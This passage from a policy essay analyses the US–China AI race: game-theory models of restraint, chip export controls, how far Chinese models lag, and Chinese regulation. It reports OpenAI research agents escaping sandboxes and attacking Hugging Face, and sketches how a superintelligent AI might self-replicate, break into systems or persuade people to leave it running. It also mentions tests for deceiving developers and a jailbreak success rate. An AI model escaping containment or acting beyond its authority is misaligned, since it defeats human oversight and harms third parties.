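The model concerns knowledge of capabilities, such as how close a rival is to the goal, so it is not an argument against a dialogue in which the two governments share testing methods or warn each other of accidents. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and that when enmity is low, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capabilities.

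The percentages aren't forecasts. The model caps enmity between teams, e, at 1, so no team can prefer a disaster to a rival's success. It also doesn't let the teams make an agreement, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could help them avoid the equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why countries invest in the race at all. The model is better evidence that a race erodes safety than that an agreement would hold.

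### Is loss of control a shared danger?

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far that a developer's mistake can hurt outsiders. OpenAI's agents could just as easily have broken into servers in another country. Rendall and colleagues expect a superintelligent system to be much harder to contain because it could spread copies of itself through the internet, break into critical systems to gain leverage, or persuade people to leave it running. It could do harm even without being hostile, by using resources that people need.

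Most failures to control AI would probably fall short of a global disaster, and many would mainly harm one country. If an American company's AI agents shut down an American power grid, China would lose little and might gain. The case for an agreement based on shared danger is therefore strongest for the most extreme disasters, for which there is the least direct evidence.

In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues rely on this survey and on company leaders' statements as evidence of how likely such outcomes are. These are opinions, and AI researchers have no special training in forecasting. Still, it is unusual for so many people in a field to say this about their own work.

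Some scholars think these fears are exaggerated. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond present understanding. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological weapons turned out to be a real danger. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that the probability isn't zero.

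An agreement may be worth keeping even if the probability of disaster is not high. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the minimum probability needed. Suppose a country gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. If it builds superintelligence alone, it gains W if the system works as intended and loses D if the system causes a disaster. When P is the probability of disaster, building alone has an expected value of (1 − P)W − PD. This is negative when P exceeds W/(W + D), so cheating then leaves the country worse off than keeping the agreement.

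If disaster is as bad as victory is good, the probability of disaster, P, must exceed 50% for a country to be better off stopping when its rival has stopped. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. These thresholds don't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped. The fear of losing matters only if the country doubts that its rival has stopped.

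One reader of the post objected that the benefit of victory might outweigh the harm of disaster, for example to a person who hopes that superintelligence will cure aging. The author replied that government decision-makers, at least, don't reason this way. That is probably true, though company heads might. The argument has a more serious problem if a leader sees only one chance in a thousand of disaster, because restraint would then make sense only if disaster were at least 999 times as bad as victory is good.

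Risk can also build up over many rounds, as in the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). The unsafe choice earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both are therefore worse off racing once the cumulative risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

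Anyone who thinks the danger is close to zero should reject limits on development. For people who take the danger seriously, uncertainty is a weak objection to limits. Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which Rendall and colleagues cite, found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The 2026 incidents make it harder to believe that there is no risk, but they don't prove that the risk is large.

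### Would the winner gain a lasting advantage?

The strongest reason to cheat on an agreement is the prospect of permanent dominance. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defense that stops every missile. Either would remove the nuclear deterrent that now protects both countries. Fearon, however, thinks countermeasures would defeat such systems even if a superintelligence designed them. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before its owner can exploit it.

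Recent experience supports those who doubt that either country can keep a large lead in AI. Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones despite the chip controls, and the dispute over distillation suggests that a lead in models is hard to protect. But today's narrow gap is not a reliable guide to the future, because a lead of a few months could grow quickly if AI begins to automate most AI research.

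The model of Roussel and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. They assume that a country which races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and they measure the cost of that catastrophe against the value of a safe victory. For two equally capable countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give the following results:

- If the winner takes everything, each country prefers to pause alongside the other once a catastrophe costs more than about 1.6 times what victory is worth.
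- If the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory, the figure falls to about 0.8.
- To make a country pause while its rival races, in the winner-takes-all case, the cost must be about 8.9 times the value of victory.

The winner-takes-all case is an assurance game between 1.6 and 8.9, a world Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". When the gap between the countries is large, the one behind has more to gain from a reckless sprint, so its threshold for pausing alongside the leader rises towards 4.2. China could therefore have more reason to cheat than the United States, even if both fear the same catastrophe.

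The model treats each country as a single rational player that chooses once between racing and pausing. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% figure is a judgment based on expert surveys. The direction of the results is more useful than the exact thresholds.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make racing for a decisive advantage attractive also make it self-defeating. A system powerful enough to overturn the military balance would be very hard to control, and a rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack first. The greater the advantage from winning, the more dangerous the race becomes. This argument is convincing for superintelligence, but less so for narrower military systems, which might give a large advantage without the risk of escaping human control.

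Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a rival would attack, since both countries have nuclear weapons and most policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a visible burst of AI self-improvement could quickly change policymakers' minds. Governments also cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so both could enter a crisis expecting to win.

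### What do the leaders believe?

Governments act on the payoffs they perceive, and Trump's statements suggest that he sees much to gain from winning and little shared danger. In September he insisted that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". If he means it, his payoffs resemble those in the version of the example where racing alone is worth 5. American policy has been less consistent than his rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues point to Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to square with an all-out race.

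They also doubt that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Wu's roadmap is evidence against this view, though he speaks for Alibaba, not the government. Xi has said that AI must remain under human control, but this is weak evidence of what he fears. As Jervis observed, a state that wants its rival to cooperate has reason to exaggerate how much it values cooperation.

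Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger. They cite Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed that year at Bletchley Park in England, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Official concern can rise quickly, but it can also fall. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Public worry has been more durable. In a February 2026 Pew poll, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.

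Even if both presidents privately feared losing control of AI, their countries might not slow down. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they design ways to coordinate that rest on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each government recognizes the danger, knows that the other does too, and knows that the other knows this. Officials can help create it without promising restraint if they tell each other what they actually fear.

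## Should the United States secure its lead before it bargains?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China takes part in the AI talks because it is behind. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said the two countries could discuss AI safety because "we are in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). He doubted there would be any talks if China were leading (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead. He explained that the Chinese will talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

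On this view, export controls help safety diplomacy because they protect the U.S. lead that gets China to negotiate. Critics think the controls are a main reason China would refuse a serious agreement.

Bessent negotiates with Chinese officials, so he may know more about their motives than outsiders do. But the United States has been ahead for as long as the two governments have discussed AI, so nobody has seen how China bargains when it is level or ahead. And if the leading country has little reason to talk, as his theory implies, a more secure lead would make Washington less willing to accept limits. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is already some evidence of this.

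### The case for strength first

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on the day of Bessent's May interview, gives the fullest version of the argument. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls, disrupted distillation and spread American AI through the world economy. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so a breakthrough released in 2028 has no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes remain, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

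Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts whether the American lead is large or small, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when it is large. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would also give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

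Some theory supports securing the lead first. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes more precautions the further ahead it is. A long lead also reduces the trust a country needs to sign an agreement, because a country that is two years ahead can restrain itself, discover some months later that its rival has cheated, and still be ahead.

Anthropic adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When an American government testing center used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are reasons to want American companies to stay ahead. However, the DeepSeek test measured how well models refuse malicious requests, which is a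 different problem from loss of control, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies and would profit from the policy it recommends.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei developed the idea into a plan for an alliance. He compared a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He therefore proposed that democracies form a coalition that shares chips and chip-making equipment freely among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. Countries would have steadily more to gain by joining and more to lose by staying out, and the coalition would admit less like-minded countries that met its standards. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) likewise see a narrow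 window for democracies to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

Amodei ideally wants the whole world to join the coalition, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression. China could not qualify just by testing its models carefully, because the Communist Party would also have to change how it governs. That may be a worthy aim, but a safety agreement requires far less, so the coalition is a better plan for outcompeting China than for reaching a deal with it.

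### Why a longer lead could make agreement harder

Critics of this approach argue that a country cannot easily persuade a rival to hold back while openly working to weaken it. Two proposals from September 2026 offer a rough test. Chinese state media denounced Amodei's proposal, which combined a slowdown with tighter export controls on chips, while Beijing accepted Bessent's incident channel, which left the controls aside. The comparison supports the critics, but only slightly. A slowdown would require China to give up a great deal and an incident channel almost nothing, so Beijing might have reacted the same way even if Amodei had left out the export controls.

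A deeper objection is that China would have little reason to accept a freeze while it is behind, even if it believed every American assurance, because a freeze would make second place permanent. In the example from the previous section, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each country and racing alone was worth 3. If being frozen in second place cut the value of mutual restraint to 3 for China, no amount of trust would make restraint its better choice.

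A common ceiling on AI capability would treat China better than a freeze. If the two governments set the ceiling somewhat above today's best models, Chinese companies could catch up to it, and the United States would give up its lead. That loss would be small if the lead were only a few months. But if the United States had spent two years building a 24-month lead, the officials and companies that built it would probably fight to keep it.

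The strategy also takes time. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, leverage gained in 2028 would come too late to prevent it.

### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why countries fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that their relative power is changing. The rising side can promise to keep to today's terms, but it will have no reason to do so once it is stronger. The declining side can foresee this, and may fight now to avoid having to accept worse terms later.

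In a made-up example, two countries divide a prize worth 100 in each of two years. If they fight, each loses 10 whoever wins, and a war in the first year settles who gets the prize in both years. The declining country has an 80% chance of winning a war in the first year but only a 30% chance in the second.

- If it fights now, the declining country can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, and its rival 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30.
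- If they split the prize 80–20 in both years, they get 160 and 40, which is better for both.
- But next year the declining country could expect only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from a war, so its rival can demand 80 instead of 20.
- Even if the rival gave up the entire prize in the first year, the declining country would end up with 100 + 20 = 120. That is less than 150, so it fights.

The settlement in this example fails even if the rival now intends to keep its promise, because nothing will hold it to that promise next year.

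In AI, either country could be the declining one. If the American lead grows as Anthropic hopes, China is declining, and Beijing would struggle to believe a promise made in 2026 that Washington would not exploit a two-year lead in 2028. Beijing would fear the kind of mismatch Amodei describes with his image of swordsmen facing marines. China would then have reason to act while it is still close, for example by stealing models, spending even more on its own chips or, in the extreme case, sabotaging American data centers. If China's chip industry catches up instead, the United States is declining, and Washington would find it just as hard to believe a Chinese promise to accept limits after overtaking it.

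Promises are easiest to keep when neither side expects the balance of power to shift much. This counts against trying to extend the US lead before bargaining, because the attempt would itself shift the balance. Dropping export controls would also shift it, in China's favor, so the same reasoning doesn't support dropping them.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Whether the balance is moving depends partly on how one measures it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a general index of AI ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on December 3, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

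The research group Epoch AI has an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses it to compare the general ability of open and closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version that covers cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own hacking tests and reports the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separates benchmarks with public questions from those with secret ones.

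| Estimate | Open-weight models | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Leading open models | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
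| *How far behind are open models?* | Leading open models | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The figures differ partly because they cover different skills and dates. Chinese companies may be closer in general ability than in hacking. On a test of assembling furniture from photographs, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months. The October cybersecurity estimate does not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4.

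The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grew to 93 days over the next month because no better open-weight model appeared. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), when it was only 52 days behind. Public benchmarks probably make trailing models look stronger than they are, because a developer can see the questions and tune a model to them.

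These methods compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they measure the distance between the two countries only indirectly. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but Anthropic says that Chinese companies have begun to keep their strongest models private. American companies also hold unreleased models, so they may have reached a given score earlier than the public record shows. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the technology analyst Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. For published models, three to seven months is a reasonable summary.

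That is far from 12 to 24 months, and the gap has not been widening. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the strength-first strategy depends on the gap starting to widen sharply.

Anthropic expects that reversal if Washington stops distillation and closes the loopholes. Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence against this. The commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that the model improved on Kimi K3 even though American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation in the meantime. This makes it harder to attribute all Chinese progress to copying, though it doesn't show that the defenses worked or that Moonshot never distilled American models.

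A lead of this size also gives limited protection, though Bessent calls it the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. It gives defenders several months to prepare, but after that anyone can download a model with the same abilities. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart describe in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to produce working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

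### How much compute does each country have?

The American advantage in compute is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The estimate relies mainly on customs records, which is possible because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher, about 18%, if one counts chips instead of computing power, because more of its chips are weaker models.

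Dividing 72 by 10 gives a ratio of about seven to one, which is also Wang's figure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Anthropic cites a forecast of about eleven to one, but that forecast depends on Washington tightening its restrictions.

Customs records of chips entering China miss the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them. Other chips reach China illegally. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries'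 trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large. Customs records probably also miss many of the chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China.

Even so, China trails the United States by much less in models than in compute. Worldwide, the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country adding one-seventh as much as its rival would need about two years to add as much per quarter as its rival does now. Chinese models are only months behind, so most of the American advantage in compute has not become an advantage in models. Followers can learn easily from what leaders publish or sell, and American companies use many of their chips to serve customers.

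Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI takes over AI research, because more chips will then mean more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Anthropic makes the same argument to support tighter controls. Parrack instead concludes that the United States already has enough of a lead to pace its development, because its real advantage is compute and not a few months of research. If so, Washington already has the strength it needs to bargain. This depends on the controls holding, and Parrack also considers the danger that China could pool its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

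### Have the controls sped up China's own chips?

Critics say that controls push China to build a chip industry that will eventually make the controls useless. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The earlier investment shows that the controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency, but they could still have accelerated it. The Huawei comparison is a stronger argument, but it is a forecast based on company roadmaps, and China could still make enough chips for a few very large training runs while producing far fewer than Nvidia.

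Sales of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China may buy under license, are a useful test. Lawder reported that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it around May 2026. Six months later, Lawder and Chiacu reported that Bessent had described a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build their own chips. He thought they were "probably many years behind" in that effort.

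Demand may be weak because Beijing is steering its companies toward domestic chips, or because they can rent better American ones abroad. The companies probably don't have enough chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company as saying that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. A likely explanation is that Chinese companies want the chips while their government fears depending on them. If so, the critics are partly right about the controls' effect on Beijing, and Anthropic is right that the controls still hurt.

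### Could chips buy safety commitments?

If China wants better chips and the United States wants safety commitments, a trade seems possible. Amodei comes close to proposing one, since a country that met his coalition's standards would gain access to the shared supply. But he wants tighter controls on China now. The Trump administration has kept chips and safety separate, and Bessent says that Trump has taken a "very firm line" against selling anything better than the H200. Congress is moving toward more controls. Pensalwar (2026) expects them to come but argues in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* that they will not be enough.

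Beijing has wanted the restrictions on the agenda since the Geneva talks of 2024, but it is unclear what China would give in return. Washington may already have given away part of its leverage. When reporters learned of the H200 approvals in May, Bessent, the official in charge of the AI talks, said he knew nothing about them and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. He was therefore apparently not using the most obvious concession available to him.

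The commitment problem makes the trade difficult for both sides. Fearon noted that bargaining is especially hard over things that are sources of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for small islands and other territory near Leningrad. The Finns feared that giving them up would leave them weaker against the next demand, and the two countries went to war. Chips are similar. China could use them to train better models and then bargain from a stronger position, and Washington could not take them back if China broke its word.

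The ban on the H20 gave China its own reason for doubt. If Beijing made a safety commitment in exchange for a chip, it could reasonably expect the United States to ban that chip too once Chinese companies depended on it.

Small steps would reduce both risks. Washington could license a fixed number of chips each quarter and stop if China failed to keep its commitments. It could also offer access to chips in data centers outside China and cut off that access at short notice. The first chips would still strengthen China somewhat, so China's commitments would have to be worth more to American security than the computing power given up.

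### What evidence would favor either side?

So far, China has kept talking despite US export controls. It agreed to AI talks in November 2023, a year after the first major restrictions, and again in May 2026, a year after the H20 ban. This counts against the claim that controls make all cooperation impossible. But China has agreed only to weak forms of coordination, so the record doesn't show that American strength can secure limits on AI development.

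The next round of controls will provide better evidence. If Bessent is right, Beijing should become more accommodating afterwards, for example by accepting a precise definition of an AI incident or a deadline for reporting one. If Beijing instead suspends or narrows the talks, as the critics would expect, the controls are reducing its cooperation with Washington.

If Chinese companies' models are still three to seven months behind American ones at the end of 2027, despite a large American advantage in compute and stronger defenses against distillation, the United States could wait indefinitely for a secure lead. If the gap grows beyond a year, Anthropic's strategy is at least achievable, and Beijing's behavior would show whether a longer American lead makes it more willing to sign an agreement or more determined to catch up.

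The most direct test would be for Washington to offer licenses for a limited number of better chips, on condition that the Chinese buyers publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. If Beijing refused while its companies were short of compute, offering chips would look like a poor way to improve safety. If it accepted and the companies published honest results, there would be a case for offering more.

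## What does Beijing want, and do both governments keep their word?

Whether Beijing would accept an offer of chips in exchange for safety tests would depend on what it wants from an AI agreement. Chinese officials said a good deal about this in 2026, as did scholars at leading universities, whose articles are a useful guide to informed opinion in China, though not to official policy. Even an agreement that suits both governments could fail if either expects the other to break it, and each can point to promises the other has dropped.

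### China's stated aims

Beijing usually puts economic development first. Xi (2026) opened *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, with innovation and open-source technology, and then turned to safety. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun Xiaobo (2026), who coordinates AI policy at the Foreign Ministry, compared development and security to the two wings of a bird. He said there can be no development without security, and that China aims to have a "smart economy and smart society" by 2035.

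Beijing's main safety aim is human control. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". An incident channel also needs early warning and emergency response, so the aim fits the September agreement. But Xi did not say which systems worry him or what a government should do when a company loses control of one.

China also wants equal standing. In *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang asked each country to respect the other's "right to development". In October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to govern AI together, and should discuss rules that could apply worldwide. Beijing also wants a central role for the United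 Nations, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports, and has helped found a world AI organization in Shanghai. The American aim is different. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying Washington would put "U.S. values" on AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

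Finally, Beijing wants an end to technology restrictions. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, by which he evidently meant export controls. The Fudan commentary calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". It also offers a Chinese explanation for the weak orders of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each approved company could buy up to 75,000, but American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, where Chinese officials feared someone could tamper with them. On this account, Beijing objects to the terms as much as to depending on American chips, and it might also object to an offer with more conditions, such as published safety tests.

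### Why American safety proposals meet suspicion

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) replies in detail to Amodei's June plan for a coalition of democracies. It concedes that his proposal for mandatory testing of powerful models would help address technical risks. But it objects that the rule would add little burden for Anthropic, which already tests its models heavily, while placing a new burden on startups, universities and open-source developers. The commentary adds that a reputation for safety would help Anthropic sell shares to the public, and that the coalition looks like an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration.

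The point about cost is weaker than it looks, because Amodei would require tests only above a compute threshold that few universities reach. A commercial motive also doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Fudan's objection about autonomous weapons is harder to answer. Amodei proposed banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic use, which would leave the United States free to use them abroad, so a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the plan protects Americans first.

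State media are harsher. Experts quoted in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) said that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse share the goal of containing China. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for restraint were still buying compute and preparing new models. That was fair in September, though Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

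These attacks rarely deny the danger. The Global Times editorial against Amodei's September essay warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) argued that naming a winner would not make the shared risks disappear. Much of the quarrel is therefore about the remedy and the people proposing it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Beijing sees an irony in Washington asking for cooperation while restricting the compute that cooperation would need (quoted in The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

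Senior Chinese scientists took up the argument at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, according to *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (International Business Times, 2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), a longer account that relies on a South China Morning Post report, makes the disagreement look smaller. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which arguably includes the OpenAI agents that escaped their sandboxes. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, and proposed regulating AI like civil aviation, a comparison Amodei also uses.

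Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, raised a problem for Gao's approach when he warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set. A government cannot restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can identify them before they act, and this uncertainty is the main argument for pacing.

### Is the concern about safety real?

Outsiders read China's position in several ways, and some think its concern about AI risk is genuine. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for international coordination. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, the heads of two state-backed laboratories, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, are among the scientists most vocal about safety. Such ideas also have an audience in China.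 AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that an influential account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, summarized an essay by Amodei faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant", although he favors chip controls and the essay is hostile to the Communist Party. These sources are better evidence of what scientists and readers think than of what the leadership thinks.

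Skeptics suspect that Beijing talks about safety to slow the United States. China does want to catch up. Chhabra (2025), who handles national security policy for Anthropic, told the US Senate that Chinese laboratories use distillation to stay close behind and that Beijing is pushing to spread its AI abroad. But if China mainly wanted to slow the United States, it should have welcomed Amodei's proposal that American companies restrain themselves. The proposal came with chip controls, which may explain why China did not welcome it, but Gao also rejected the idea of slowing down.

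A third interpretation is that Beijing wants status. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) reported no sign in July that China wanted to slow down, but said it was building a rival governance body. Fudan's commentary on the May summit emphasizes Bessent's phrase "two AI superpowers", which it interprets as the first public American admission that China is a peer. Talks between equals bring Beijing prestige at home and abroad regardless of what they achieve.

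These motives can coexist, and different officials may hold different ones. Which motive dominates may not matter much for an agreement on incidents, since a wish for status is enough to get Chinese officials to negotiate. It would matter for limits on development, because a government that wanted only status would have no reason to accept them. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that talks need a "green light from the top in China". Xi's public support for human control is vague, but it gives officials permission to discuss the subject.

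### What China requires of its AI companies

China regulates AI services more heavily than the United States does, but most of its binding rules concern the content that models produce for the public. Sun's list of domestic measures includes both these content rules and guidance on wider dangers. The table separates the main measures up to 2025.

| Measure | Took effect or appeared | Binding? | Main concern |
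|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | August 2023 | Yes | Content, personal data and users' rights |
| Basic security requirements, a technical standard | February 2024 | In practice, for companies that need approval | Mostly content |
| Rules on labeling AI-generated material | September 2025 | Yes | Deception and fake media |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised September 2025 | No | All risks, including weapons and loss of control |

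Under the Interim Measures, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Its model must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the state. The technical standard for testing this lists 31 risks, from subversion and discrimination to the theft of business secrets. A tester asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

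A model could pass this test and still be able to break out of a sandbox or help someone make a biological weapon, because the standard hardly measures either ability. DeepSeek's poor result in the American test of malicious requests suggests that good political filtering does not bring good protection against other misuse. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese services can add filters that a downloaded model lacks.

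The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased research models, so a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory could begin outside the main approval system. The Governance Framework covers loss of control, but only as guidance. Sun said in August that China was speeding up AI legislation, which could turn some of that guidance into law.

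Still, because of the content rules, Chinese officials already know which companies run large public services and can keep a model off the market until it passes a test. They could add questions about weapons or hacking to this process. Washington would have to build more of such a system from scratch.

### What Chinese laboratories publish

Chinese companies have made promises about severe risks but have published little about how they keep them. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments covering safety testing and more openness about how models work. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes these commitments as similar to those of Western companies. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had signed an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a plan for severe risks by February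 2025. It missed the deadline, as did several Western signatories.

The strongest Chinese work comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" that a model should never cross and "yellow lines" that should trigger closer checks. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons, deception of the developer and self-replication. It found that some models had crossed yellow lines, but none had crossed a red one. These results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, the work shows that Chinese researchers can run the tests an agreement would need and worry about many of the same failures as American researchers.

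It is less clear who could speak for China on such matters. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself as the counterpart of the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. It is a network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies, and has no regulatory powers. The Cyberspace Administration enforces the content rules, and the Foreign Ministry handles diplomacy. An American official with an urgent technical question might therefore need several Chinese institutions to agree on an answer.

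### China's record

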